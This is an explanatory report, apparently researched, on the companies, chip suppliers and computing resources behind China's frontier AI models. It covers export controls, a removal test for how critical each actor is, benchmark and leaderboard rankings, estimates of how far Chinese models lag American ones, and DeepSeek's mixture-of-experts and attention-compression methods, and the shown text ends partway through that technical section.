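# The companies, scientists and computing suppliers behind China's frontier AI, and how they are identified

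## What makes an actor critical to frontier AI?

Most of the world's leading AI models come from the United States and China, and the Chinese models depend on a fairly small set of organisations. Young companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai exist mainly to train models. The internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also train models, but their businesses in shopping, video, games and cloud services are much larger. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC makes chips for Huawei and others. Governments, investors and rival companies want to know which of these organisations matter most, and they have to judge this largely without inside information.

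A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. General-purpose means that one model can write, translate, program and analyse documents. A model stops being a frontier model once newer ones are well ahead of it. DeepSeek's R1, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers, was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025, but newer models have long since overtaken it.

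Many Chinese frontier models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's weights, or parameters. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen family of models, as Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives. Most leading American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's own service.

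### From chip factory to released model

A leading model requires data, specialised labour and compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of acquiring all three from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Since chips differ widely, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100 chip and multiply by the number of chips. According to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, so two fleets with the same H100e can still differ considerably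 in memory speed, reliability and software.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces an AI chip from specification to data centre. A design company lays out the circuits with specialised software, a foundry fabricates the chip, and other firms assemble and test it. Foundries manufacture chips designed by other companies, as TSMC in Taiwan does for Nvidia and SMIC does for Huawei. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply essentially all of the world's HBM, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain.

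The finished chips go into data centres, which need land, cooling, networks and a lot of electricity. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, an Amazon site for the American developer Anthropic, held roughly 700,000 H100e, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion to build and equip. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. According to Chan in April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in that year alone.

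A developer need not own the chips it uses, because it can rent access to chips in a data centre abroad. A Beijing laboratory could, for example, train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. The difference between renting and importing matters because US export controls require a licence to supply advanced chips or chip-making tools to Chinese companies. When Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory. Since 19 November 2026, the rules have also covered remote access. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.

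Once a developer has secured compute, its own staff collect and clean data. This step is difficult. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered". During pre-training, the next stage, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from the data. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. This stage uses less compute and more skilled labour. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, publishes its weights, or does both.

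Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, shortens part of this work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, records that DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to a set of much smaller models. Distillation helps a follower keep up, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot by itself advance the best capability available, because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

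### Famous, good, hard to replace

DeepSeek is by far the best-known Chinese AI developer. After it released R1, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US history. The loss reflects how surprised investors were, but it is weak evidence of how much Chinese AI depends on DeepSeek. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the company has received disproportionate attention, because more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open-weight models and the leading group could change within months.

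A laboratory can make good models and still be easy to replace. On 4 December 2025, 22 open-weight releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of answers. If one of those laboratories closed, its users could switch to a nearly equal model the same day.

Hardly anyone has heard of the suppliers at the other extreme. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. Akimitsu uses gallium to show why price is a poor guide to importance. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium accounted for a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by a tenth of one percent. But having no gallium would stop production of that chip, whatever the buyer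 was willing to pay.

Akimitsu also scores each stage of the chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four equal firms give a score of 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Frontier models are the part of the chain with the most alternatives. In July 2026 their use scored about 1,150 worldwide, measured on a single platform that routes requests to many models. The score was 4,174 for HBM, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, and 10,000 for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

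These figures cover the world market, but Chinese buyers cannot buy from every supplier in it. Where export controls shut out ASML or the foreign memory makers, a domestic firm with a negligible global share may be the only supplier left. The index helps locate the stages where one firm could matter enormously, but it does not identify which Chinese firm that is.

### The removal test

A removal test makes "hard to replace" more precise. It asks how much slower China's frontier AI would advance without a given actor, once others had filled the gap as best they could:

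C(i, T) = P(T) − P₋ᵢ(T)

An actor's criticality, C, is the progress that would be lost over a period T without it. It equals P(T) − P₋ᵢ(T), where P(T) is the progress made with everyone present and P₋ᵢ(T) is the progress made without actor i, after substitution. Substitution includes whatever the others would actually do, such as hiring the lost staff, finding another supplier, building on a rival's open-weight model or redesigning a product around a missing part. Progress can conveniently be measured in months at the normal pace, so P for a two-year period is 24.

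In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a country has three similar laboratories and the best one closes. The other two hire its researchers, but the disruption slows national progress by a quarter for four months, after which it returns to normal. The closure therefore delays the country's progress by 4 × ¼, or one month.

If the country instead keeps the laboratory but loses its only large supplier of a scarce component, progress continues as before for six months while chip makers use up their stocks. The pace then drops by two-thirds until new factories open at the end of the second year, so the country loses 18 × ⅔, or twelve, months of progress. The new factories are bigger than the old ones, so from the third year the pace is a quarter above normal. By the end of the fifth year, the country has regained 36 × ¼, or nine, of the twelve months.

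| Actor removed (invented numbers) | Cost over six months | Cost over two years | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three similar laboratories | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Only large supplier of a scarce component | 0 | 12 months | 3 months |

Over six months, the laboratory is more critical than the supplier. Over two years the supplier matters twelve times as much as the laboratory, and over five years three times as much. The five-year figure assumes that someone builds replacement factories. If nobody ever does, the five-year loss is 54 × ⅔, or 36 months. Calling a company "critical" therefore means little without specifying a period, and over long periods, how critical it is depends almost entirely on whether a replacement arrives at all.

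Some evidence supports the example in broad terms. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that additional chip manufacturing capacity takes years to build, even with free access to the best tools. Researchers can change employers much faster. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes Chinese AI companies poaching one another's staff with offers in the millions, in an industry whose centres all lie within a two-hour flight. It is less clear whether a broken-up team does equally good work at its new employers. The closest thing to a real experiment in removing an actor is research from outside AI, cited by Akimitsu, on natural disasters that struck suppliers. It found that customers suffered most where the lost input was specific and hard to substitute.

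Actors' scores on the test can't simply be added together. If either of two suppliers could meet the whole country's needs, removing one would cause no delay, but removing both might cause a delay of a year. The effect also depends on how an actor is removed. A laboratory's researchers can join competitors at home if it goes bankrupt, but not if they emigrate.

Nobody can observe P₋ᵢ, so outsiders have to estimate it. Most work from public evidence, which is information anyone can lawfully obtain, such as a technical paper that lists its authors or a satellite image of a data centre under construction. Intelligence services call this open-source intelligence. The estimates are most useful when they help answer an intelligence question, which is a specific question about an actor's capability, resources, intentions or ties that a government needs answered to make a decision. For example, an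 official deciding on a chip licence might ask "How many H100e can DeepSeek use to train its next model?", whereas "Is China catching up?" is too vague to count as an intelligence question.

### Chokepoints or a community

People who study Chinese AI disagree about what a complete set of removal tests would show. On one view a few chokepoints decide the outcome. David Feith of the Hudson Institute calls compute "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race" and points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have themselves described the lack of advanced chips as their major constraint. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made the numerical case in December 2025. He assumed, generously, that Huawei would raise its output from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Its total computing power would still fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because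 Nvidia's output is growing faster. If this is right, a foundry or a memory supplier should have a very large removal cost and any single laboratory a small one. (Which component is scarcest is disputed: Epoch AI names memory as Huawei's near-term limit, Chan the foundries.)

The rival view is that a broad, openly publishing community makes any single actor replaceable. Luong describes "shared technical commons" in which Chinese laboratories refine one another's models. DeepSeek built one of its small reasoning models on Alibaba's Qwen, and ByteDance made a widely downloaded video-captioning model from another Qwen release. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) go further in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, associating US restrictions with a more distributed and potentially more resilient Chinese ecosystem. They counted how often developers copied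 language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to modify them. Around major US policy events, the weekly count rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

That is a real difference but a modest one, about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and it is a correlation. It also concerns people who adapt models. A thousand developers adapting Qwen do not add up to a second organisation able to train Qwen from scratch. The community view depends, too, on companies continuing to publish. They were still doing so in August 2026, despite recurring speculation that Beijing would stop them, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

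The two camps are partly talking about different actors, and both could be right, since laboratories might be replaceable even if chip suppliers are not. They disagree about whether clever methods and shared models can make up for missing hardware. Chinese laboratories have so far stayed within several months or so of the American frontier with far less compute, which seems to support the community view. But the likely reasons Chan lists include smuggled chips and rented foreign compute as well as more efficient models and distillation. To the extent that smuggling and renting explain the small gap, Chinese developers have been getting around the chokepoint, and tighter enforcement would hurt them. Any part explained by efficiency instead means they need less of the restricted hardware. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but thinks they are unlikely to halt its progress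 in the long run.

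## How do analysts rank AI developers from public evidence?

Outsiders trying to estimate how much China's AI would lose without a given developer first need to know how good that developer's models are and how many people use them. Tests and user votes measure quality, while downloads and paid traffic measure use. Technical papers, official registers and stock-market filings provide some information about the organisation behind the models. Each measure favours a different kind of company, so published rankings often differ.

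### Tests and votes

The most widely quoted scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, with equal weight given to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One coding test has 132 tasks from real software projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Another test has 40 research-level physics questions. In the version launched on 27 October 2026, 60 percent of the index depends on questions or answers that the public cannot see, which makes it harder for developers to train for the tests.

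On 5 December 2026, the highest Artificial Analysis score for a Chinese model was 47. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro shared it with M4, a new model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Kimi scored 68 percent to M4's 56 on tasks done through a computer's command line, but M4 led by 33 to 25 on the software-project test.

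Scores are comparable only within one version of the index. On 23 October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, three points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and Kimi's score fell to 46, 12 points behind Claude's 58. MiniMax's previous model, M3, scored 44 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*) and scores 19 on the new version. The models did not get worse, but the newer tests contain more long, unfamiliar tasks, where Chinese models are weaker. The larger gap is therefore probably the better guide to difficult work, and the smaller one to everyday requests. Scores also depend on a model's settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 when it reasons for as long as it can and 35 at its lowest setting, which costs a tenth as much.

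On Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site turns the votes into points on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model that leads another by d points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer Gemini to Kimi only about 56 percent of the time. The order of the Chinese models is even less informative, because four of them had between 1,482 and 1,488 points, with margins of error of 4 to 8 points.

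Popularity also differs from ability, since Kimi K3 ranked above its more capable successor, K3.1 Pro. Results vary by task too. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth in the separate ranking for web page design. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 entered that ranking in July ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, Kimi K3 was 22nd there too.

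The third main tester is a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. It usually examines one Chinese model at a time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing any results and included two that it considered free of leaked questions. It then treated models as pupils and tasks as exam questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model therefore gets a high rating by solving tasks that most others fail, and CAISI can compare models that were not all given the same tests.

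DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known public set of science questions, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Overall, CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high as DeepSeek's.

CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China and restricts its chip supply, so readers have reason to examine its choices closely. Its method is fairly sound. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on chips it rented itself, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. However, its evaluations can be narrow. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 only on hacking for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of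 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it relied on a single test with 41 tasks.

### Downloads and paid use

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, a website that counts each model's downloads. The count is a rough sign of interest among programmers and researchers. It favours small models, which a student can run on one machine, and automated systems inflate it by downloading the same files repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve ten million customers adds only one to the count. Closed models can't be downloaded, so the count leaves them out.

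Paid traffic is better evidence that a model is useful, because customers can leave. OpenRouter, an American service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account, publishes how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model processes. Its count for the year to November 2025 put DeepSeek first among developers of open-weight models, with more than twice the traffic of Alibaba's Qwen. MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot also made the worldwide top ten.

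OpenRouter's data cover only a small part of the market. They exclude customers who buy directly from Alibaba, use a phone app or run a private copy of a model, and few Chinese companies need an American intermediary to reach a Chinese model. Token counts also favor models that produce longer outputs. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 produced about 43,000 tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, and MiniMax-M3 produced about 24,000. If customers had given both models the same work, Z.ai's traffic would have looked about 1.8 times as large as MiniMax's.

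### Papers, registers and prospectuses

Developers often publish a technical report with a new model, describing its design, training and test results. MiniMax, for instance, states that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. Anyone with a model's weights can check such figures, but M4's weights were not yet public on 5 December. Claims about training costs are much harder to check. Test results need the most caution, because the developer chooses which ones to publish. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with one eight months old. Reports also list their authors, which helps analysts trace who works where.

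Chinese regulatory filings cover many companies that publish no papers. Most companies that offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first register it, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services and the companies behind them. The lists show that a service exists and roughly when it could legally launch, but not how good it is. Their hundreds of entries range from leading laboratories to small firms with a single chatbot. Models that a company uses only internally do not have to appear.

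A prospectus, which a company publishes before selling shares to the public, is the best of these sources on a company's finances. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose audited revenue, losses and research spending, with legal penalties for false statements. The market rankings in a prospectus are less reliable than the accounts, because they usually come from a consultant the company pays, and a category such as "independent developers" can exclude its largest rivals. Private companies don't have to publish anything comparable. Large listed groups such as Alibaba and Tencent report every quarter, but model development is a small part of their accounts.

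### Nineteen laboratories in five tiers

*Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* is the best-known ranking that covers the whole field rather than one measure. It was published in the summer of 2025 in Interconnects, the newsletter of the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert. It ranks 19 laboratories by the quality and quantity of what they had openly released, and explicitly not by raw ability. The ranking relies on expert judgement, without a scoring formula.

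DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team formed the top tier, "at the frontier". DeepSeek earned its place with its V3 and R1 models and their wide commercial use, and Qwen by steadily releasing models in all sizes. Moonshot and Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, were "close competitors" that still had to show they could keep pace. The third tier, "noteworthy", consisted of StepFun, Tencent, RedNote, MiniMax, Skywork and the InternLM group, which has close ties to the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. ByteDance, Xiaomi, Baidu and the university-linked community OpenBMB were "on the rise". Five others, including Huawei, received honourable mentions.

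MiniMax has since risen from the third tier to tie for the highest Chinese score, and Moonshot has overtaken both members of the top tier on that index. In late October, DeepSeek's best model on it, the very cheap V4.1 Flash, scored 32, compared with 46 for Moonshot's Kimi. The lead also changed several times before then. CAISI judged a Moonshot model the most capable in China in November 2025, and in April 2026 it rated DeepSeek V4 Pro above every Chinese model it had tested. By June, Z.ai led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, seven points ahead of MiniMax and DeepSeek. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a "rotating cast of dozens", which is about right for the number of good developers, though far fewer have led.

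The table compares the Interconnects tiers with three other lists. The Artificial Analysis column shows which developers' models appear on the comparison chart in Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, from early December 2026. The Arena column shows which developers placed in the top 30 for text, web-page design or agent tasks in the November week described above. The OpenRouter column shows which were among the top ten open-weight developers by traffic.

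| Developer | Interconnects tier, summer 2025 | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Arena, November 2026 | OpenRouter, year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tencent | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| StepFun | 3 | Yes | No | No |
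| Baidu | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Xiaomi | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| ByteDance | 4 | No | No | No |
| Huawei | 5 | No | No | No |
| Eight others | 3 to 5 | No | No | No |

Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai appear on all four lists. All of them release strong general-purpose models, publish many of the weights and sell to customers abroad, so they do well on each measure. MiniMax misses the Arena list because its M4 came out a few weeks too late. The lists disagree partly because they differ in length. Interconnects lists 19 Chinese developers, whereas the OpenRouter top ten also includes American and European ones.

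Rankings can badly misrepresent developers such as ByteDance and Huawei. ByteDance appears only on the Interconnects list, where it ranks low because it had openly released research models but few flagship ones. The OpenRouter ranking leaves out closed models, and the Artificial Analysis chart shows only 30 of the 777 models in its database, so ByteDance's absence from these two is very weak evidence that its models are poor. Huawei, according to Interconnects, releases models mostly to demonstrate its chips, and no ranking of models can reflect how much other developers need those chips.

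### How many months behind?

Analysts often express the distance between Chinese and American AI in months. The usual calculation takes a Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first reached it:

lag = (date of the Chinese model) − (date when an American model first scored as high)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to open-weight models, using a second Artificial Analysis index that keeps one scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so this lag had grown to 93 days. Counted from 23 October, when customers could first pay to use Kimi, the lag at release was 52 days.

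Other estimates range from three to eight months. Recorded Future, a security intelligence company, made one of the earlier ones in a broad comparison of the two countries' AI sectors.

| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese models generally | 3 to 6 months |
| April 2026 | Testimony to the US Congress | Chinese models generally | About 7 months |
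| May 2026 | CAISI | Best Chinese models, on public and private tests | About 8 months |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January, on average | 4 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Best open-weight model that day | 93 days |

These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The choice of tests is probably the main reason they differ. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The CAISI figure, which rests partly on private tests, is close to the private-test range, and the Epoch AI figure falls within the public-test range.

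The date of measurement matters almost as much, because a lag falls when a new model appears and then grows by a day each day until the next one. Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how people began to ask whether Chinese AI was finished. CAISI smooths out such swings by fitting a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines, but this means a sudden advance takes time to show.

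Estimates of how far a Chinese model trails American ones can differ widely, even for one model on one date. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Raschka gives 95 days and 佘 gives about four months. The shortest figure may reflect how recently the few American models ahead of Kimi had come out, rather than how long ago an American model first matched it. Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading American models at hacking.

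Some analysts express the US-China performance gap as a percentage rather than in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. But later that month, Kimi's 12-point deficit on the new Artificial Analysis index was equivalent to 21 percent. A percentage depends on how hard the tests are, and analysts cannot convert it into time without knowing how fast scores are rising.

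A reasonable estimate for early December 2026 is that released Chinese models lag by about three months on broad test averages. The lag is probably greater on private tests and long, unfamiliar tasks. These estimates don't show how capable the models would be if Chinese developers had worked alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the ability that comes from domestic chips, people and data from the ability that comes from smuggled chips and American models.

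### Who looks stronger than they are

Nearly all these measures favour companies that publish. A laboratory that releases its models' weights gets downloads, independent tests, academic citations and press coverage, while an equally good one that keeps its models inside its own apps gets few of these. A lack of public evidence about a company is therefore a stronger sign that it publishes little than that its models are weak.

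Public evidence doesn't cover unreleased models in either country, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Release dates alone can't show whether American or Chinese companies hold their best models back for longer. If American companies do, China's true lag is larger than the published one, and if Chinese companies do, it is smaller.

Developers can also train for a test, deliberately or by accident, because public questions and answers end up in the text that models learn from. Private tests reduce this problem but don't remove it, because when a tester can reach a model only through the developer's service, as with M4 in early December, the questions pass through the developer's computers. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 by running the published weights itself, which is impossible with a closed model.

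Finally, many reports may rest on one measurement. Willison, 佘, IT之家 and Flanders-China all quote Artificial Analysis scores. Raschka's lag estimate also uses the company's data, as does *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind in June 2026. If Artificial Analysis had misjudged Chinese models, all six would be wrong in the same direction. An analyst who wants a second opinion needs a source that ran different tests, such as CAISI.

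## Which independent Chinese laboratories matter most?

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun do most of China's frontier work outside the large internet groups. They are independent in that their main business is building models, although Alibaba and Tencent own stakes in several. DeepSeek has contributed the most methods that others now use, but Moonshot and MiniMax have since released models that score well above its best model. The leader has changed so often that no laboratory looks irreplaceable for more than a few months.

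### The five companies

High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades with computer models, founded DeepSeek in 2023. At first the fund paid for everything and DeepSeek had no plans to seek other investors, according to *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. By 2026, DeepSeek's backers included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek released its newest main model, V4.1 Flash, on 10 September 2026. It has 552 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). V4 is larger, and *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes it as DeepSeek's first trillion-parameter model. Even so, DeepSeek now sends requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash (TechNode, *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1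 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash*, 2026).

DeepSeek has its own Nvidia chips and, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Its main weakness is that rivals' models have become more capable than its own. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described the August version of V4 Pro as an attempt to regain ground in China.

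Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba is a major shareholder. Moonshot's flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2, on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. Its best-known technical contribution is a way of keeping very large training runs stable.

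Kimi's main weakness is cost. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, while V4.1 Flash would fit on seven. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10 per million output tokens, about 17 times DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.60. Moonshot also publishes K3 under its own licence, which places conditions on use, while DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

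Z.ai, also called Zhipu, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in 2019. It is now a public company in Hong Kong and, like DeepSeek, is building a gigawatt-scale data centre. It released its latest flagship, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model performs at the level of models with two to three trillion parameters. The previous flagship, GLM-5.3, has the same base as GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2's size as 753 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token.

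Outside research groups use Z.ai's slime, a program for running reinforcement learning on many chips, but Z.ai has borrowed more model design from others than it has supplied. Its models have been strongest at programming, and The Decoder judged GLM-5.1 weaker at reasoning. Z.ai still earns much of its money by installing models on site at Chinese companies and government bodies, which limits how large those models can be. Foreign sales are growing. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) links to an October report that Amazon's cloud service had begun selling access to GLM-5.3 for a share of the revenue.

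MiniMax started in Shanghai around the beginning of 2022. Unlike the others, it built much of its early business on consumer apps abroad, including a video generator and an app for chatting with fictional characters. It is also listed in Hong Kong. Its new flagship model, M4, is almost as large as Kimi K3. The company's *MiniMax-M1* paper (2025) describes training on 512 H800 chips and calculates their cost at rental rates.

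That paper also introduced CISPO, a reinforcement learning method. Standard methods ignore a token in an update if its probability has already shifted too far, which often discards rare but useful words such as "however", where a model changes its line of reasoning. CISPO keeps these tokens in the update but limits their influence. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, adopted the method. MiniMax's weakness is that it has been among the top laboratories only since M4.

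StepFun, founded in Shanghai in 2023 by former Microsoft staff, raised more than five billion yuan in January 2026 from Tencent, Shanghai state funds and others. In February it released Step 3.5 Flash, which has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion at a time. Its *Step-3* paper (2025) proposes running a model's attention on one group of chips and its remaining calculations on another, so that each runs on suitable hardware. ByteDance published a similar idea a few months earlier, so it is difficult to tell how much StepFun influenced its rivals. StepFun's main weakness is that it has never led the field. Little is public about where it trains its models.

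### How DeepSeek made large models cheap

DeepSeek is influential because of three methods it described in papers between January 2024 and January 2025. They reduce the computation needed for each token, the memory needed for long texts, and the human effort needed to teach a model to reason.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network transforms the result. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the whole of every network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token:

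output = h + S(h) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(h)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the token, S is a shared expert that processes every token, Eᵢ are the selected experts, and gᵢ are the weights the router assigns to them.

Google and others had already built mixture-of-experts models when Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek argued in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) for much smaller experts. A router that selects 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and selecting 8 of 64 takes the same amount of calculation but allows more than four billion combinations, so experts can specialise much more narrowly. In DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, most layers have 256 experts plus a shared one, and the router selects eight of the 256. Each token therefore uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5 percent.

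Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for this imbalance during training, which somewhat reduced quality. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a small bonus to each expert's selection score, lowering the bonus when the expert has received too many tokens and raising it when too few. The bonus affects which experts the router selects, but not how much weight their output gets.

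Attention compression deals with memory. To write the next token, a model compares it with every earlier one, using two lists of numbers called keys and values. The model stores these to avoid recalculating them, and the store grows with the length of the text. In a model with V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V2* paper (2024) introduced a method that squeezes them into one short list:

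c = Wh, then k = Uc and v = Vc

DeepSeek-V3 uses a trained matrix to compress each token's representation into a shorter list of numbers. When needed, it rebuilds the token's keys and values from that list with two other trained matrices. For each token, the model stores 512 compressed numbers in each layer, plus 64 that record the token's position. For a document of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this reduces the stored data from about 400 gigabytes to 7.

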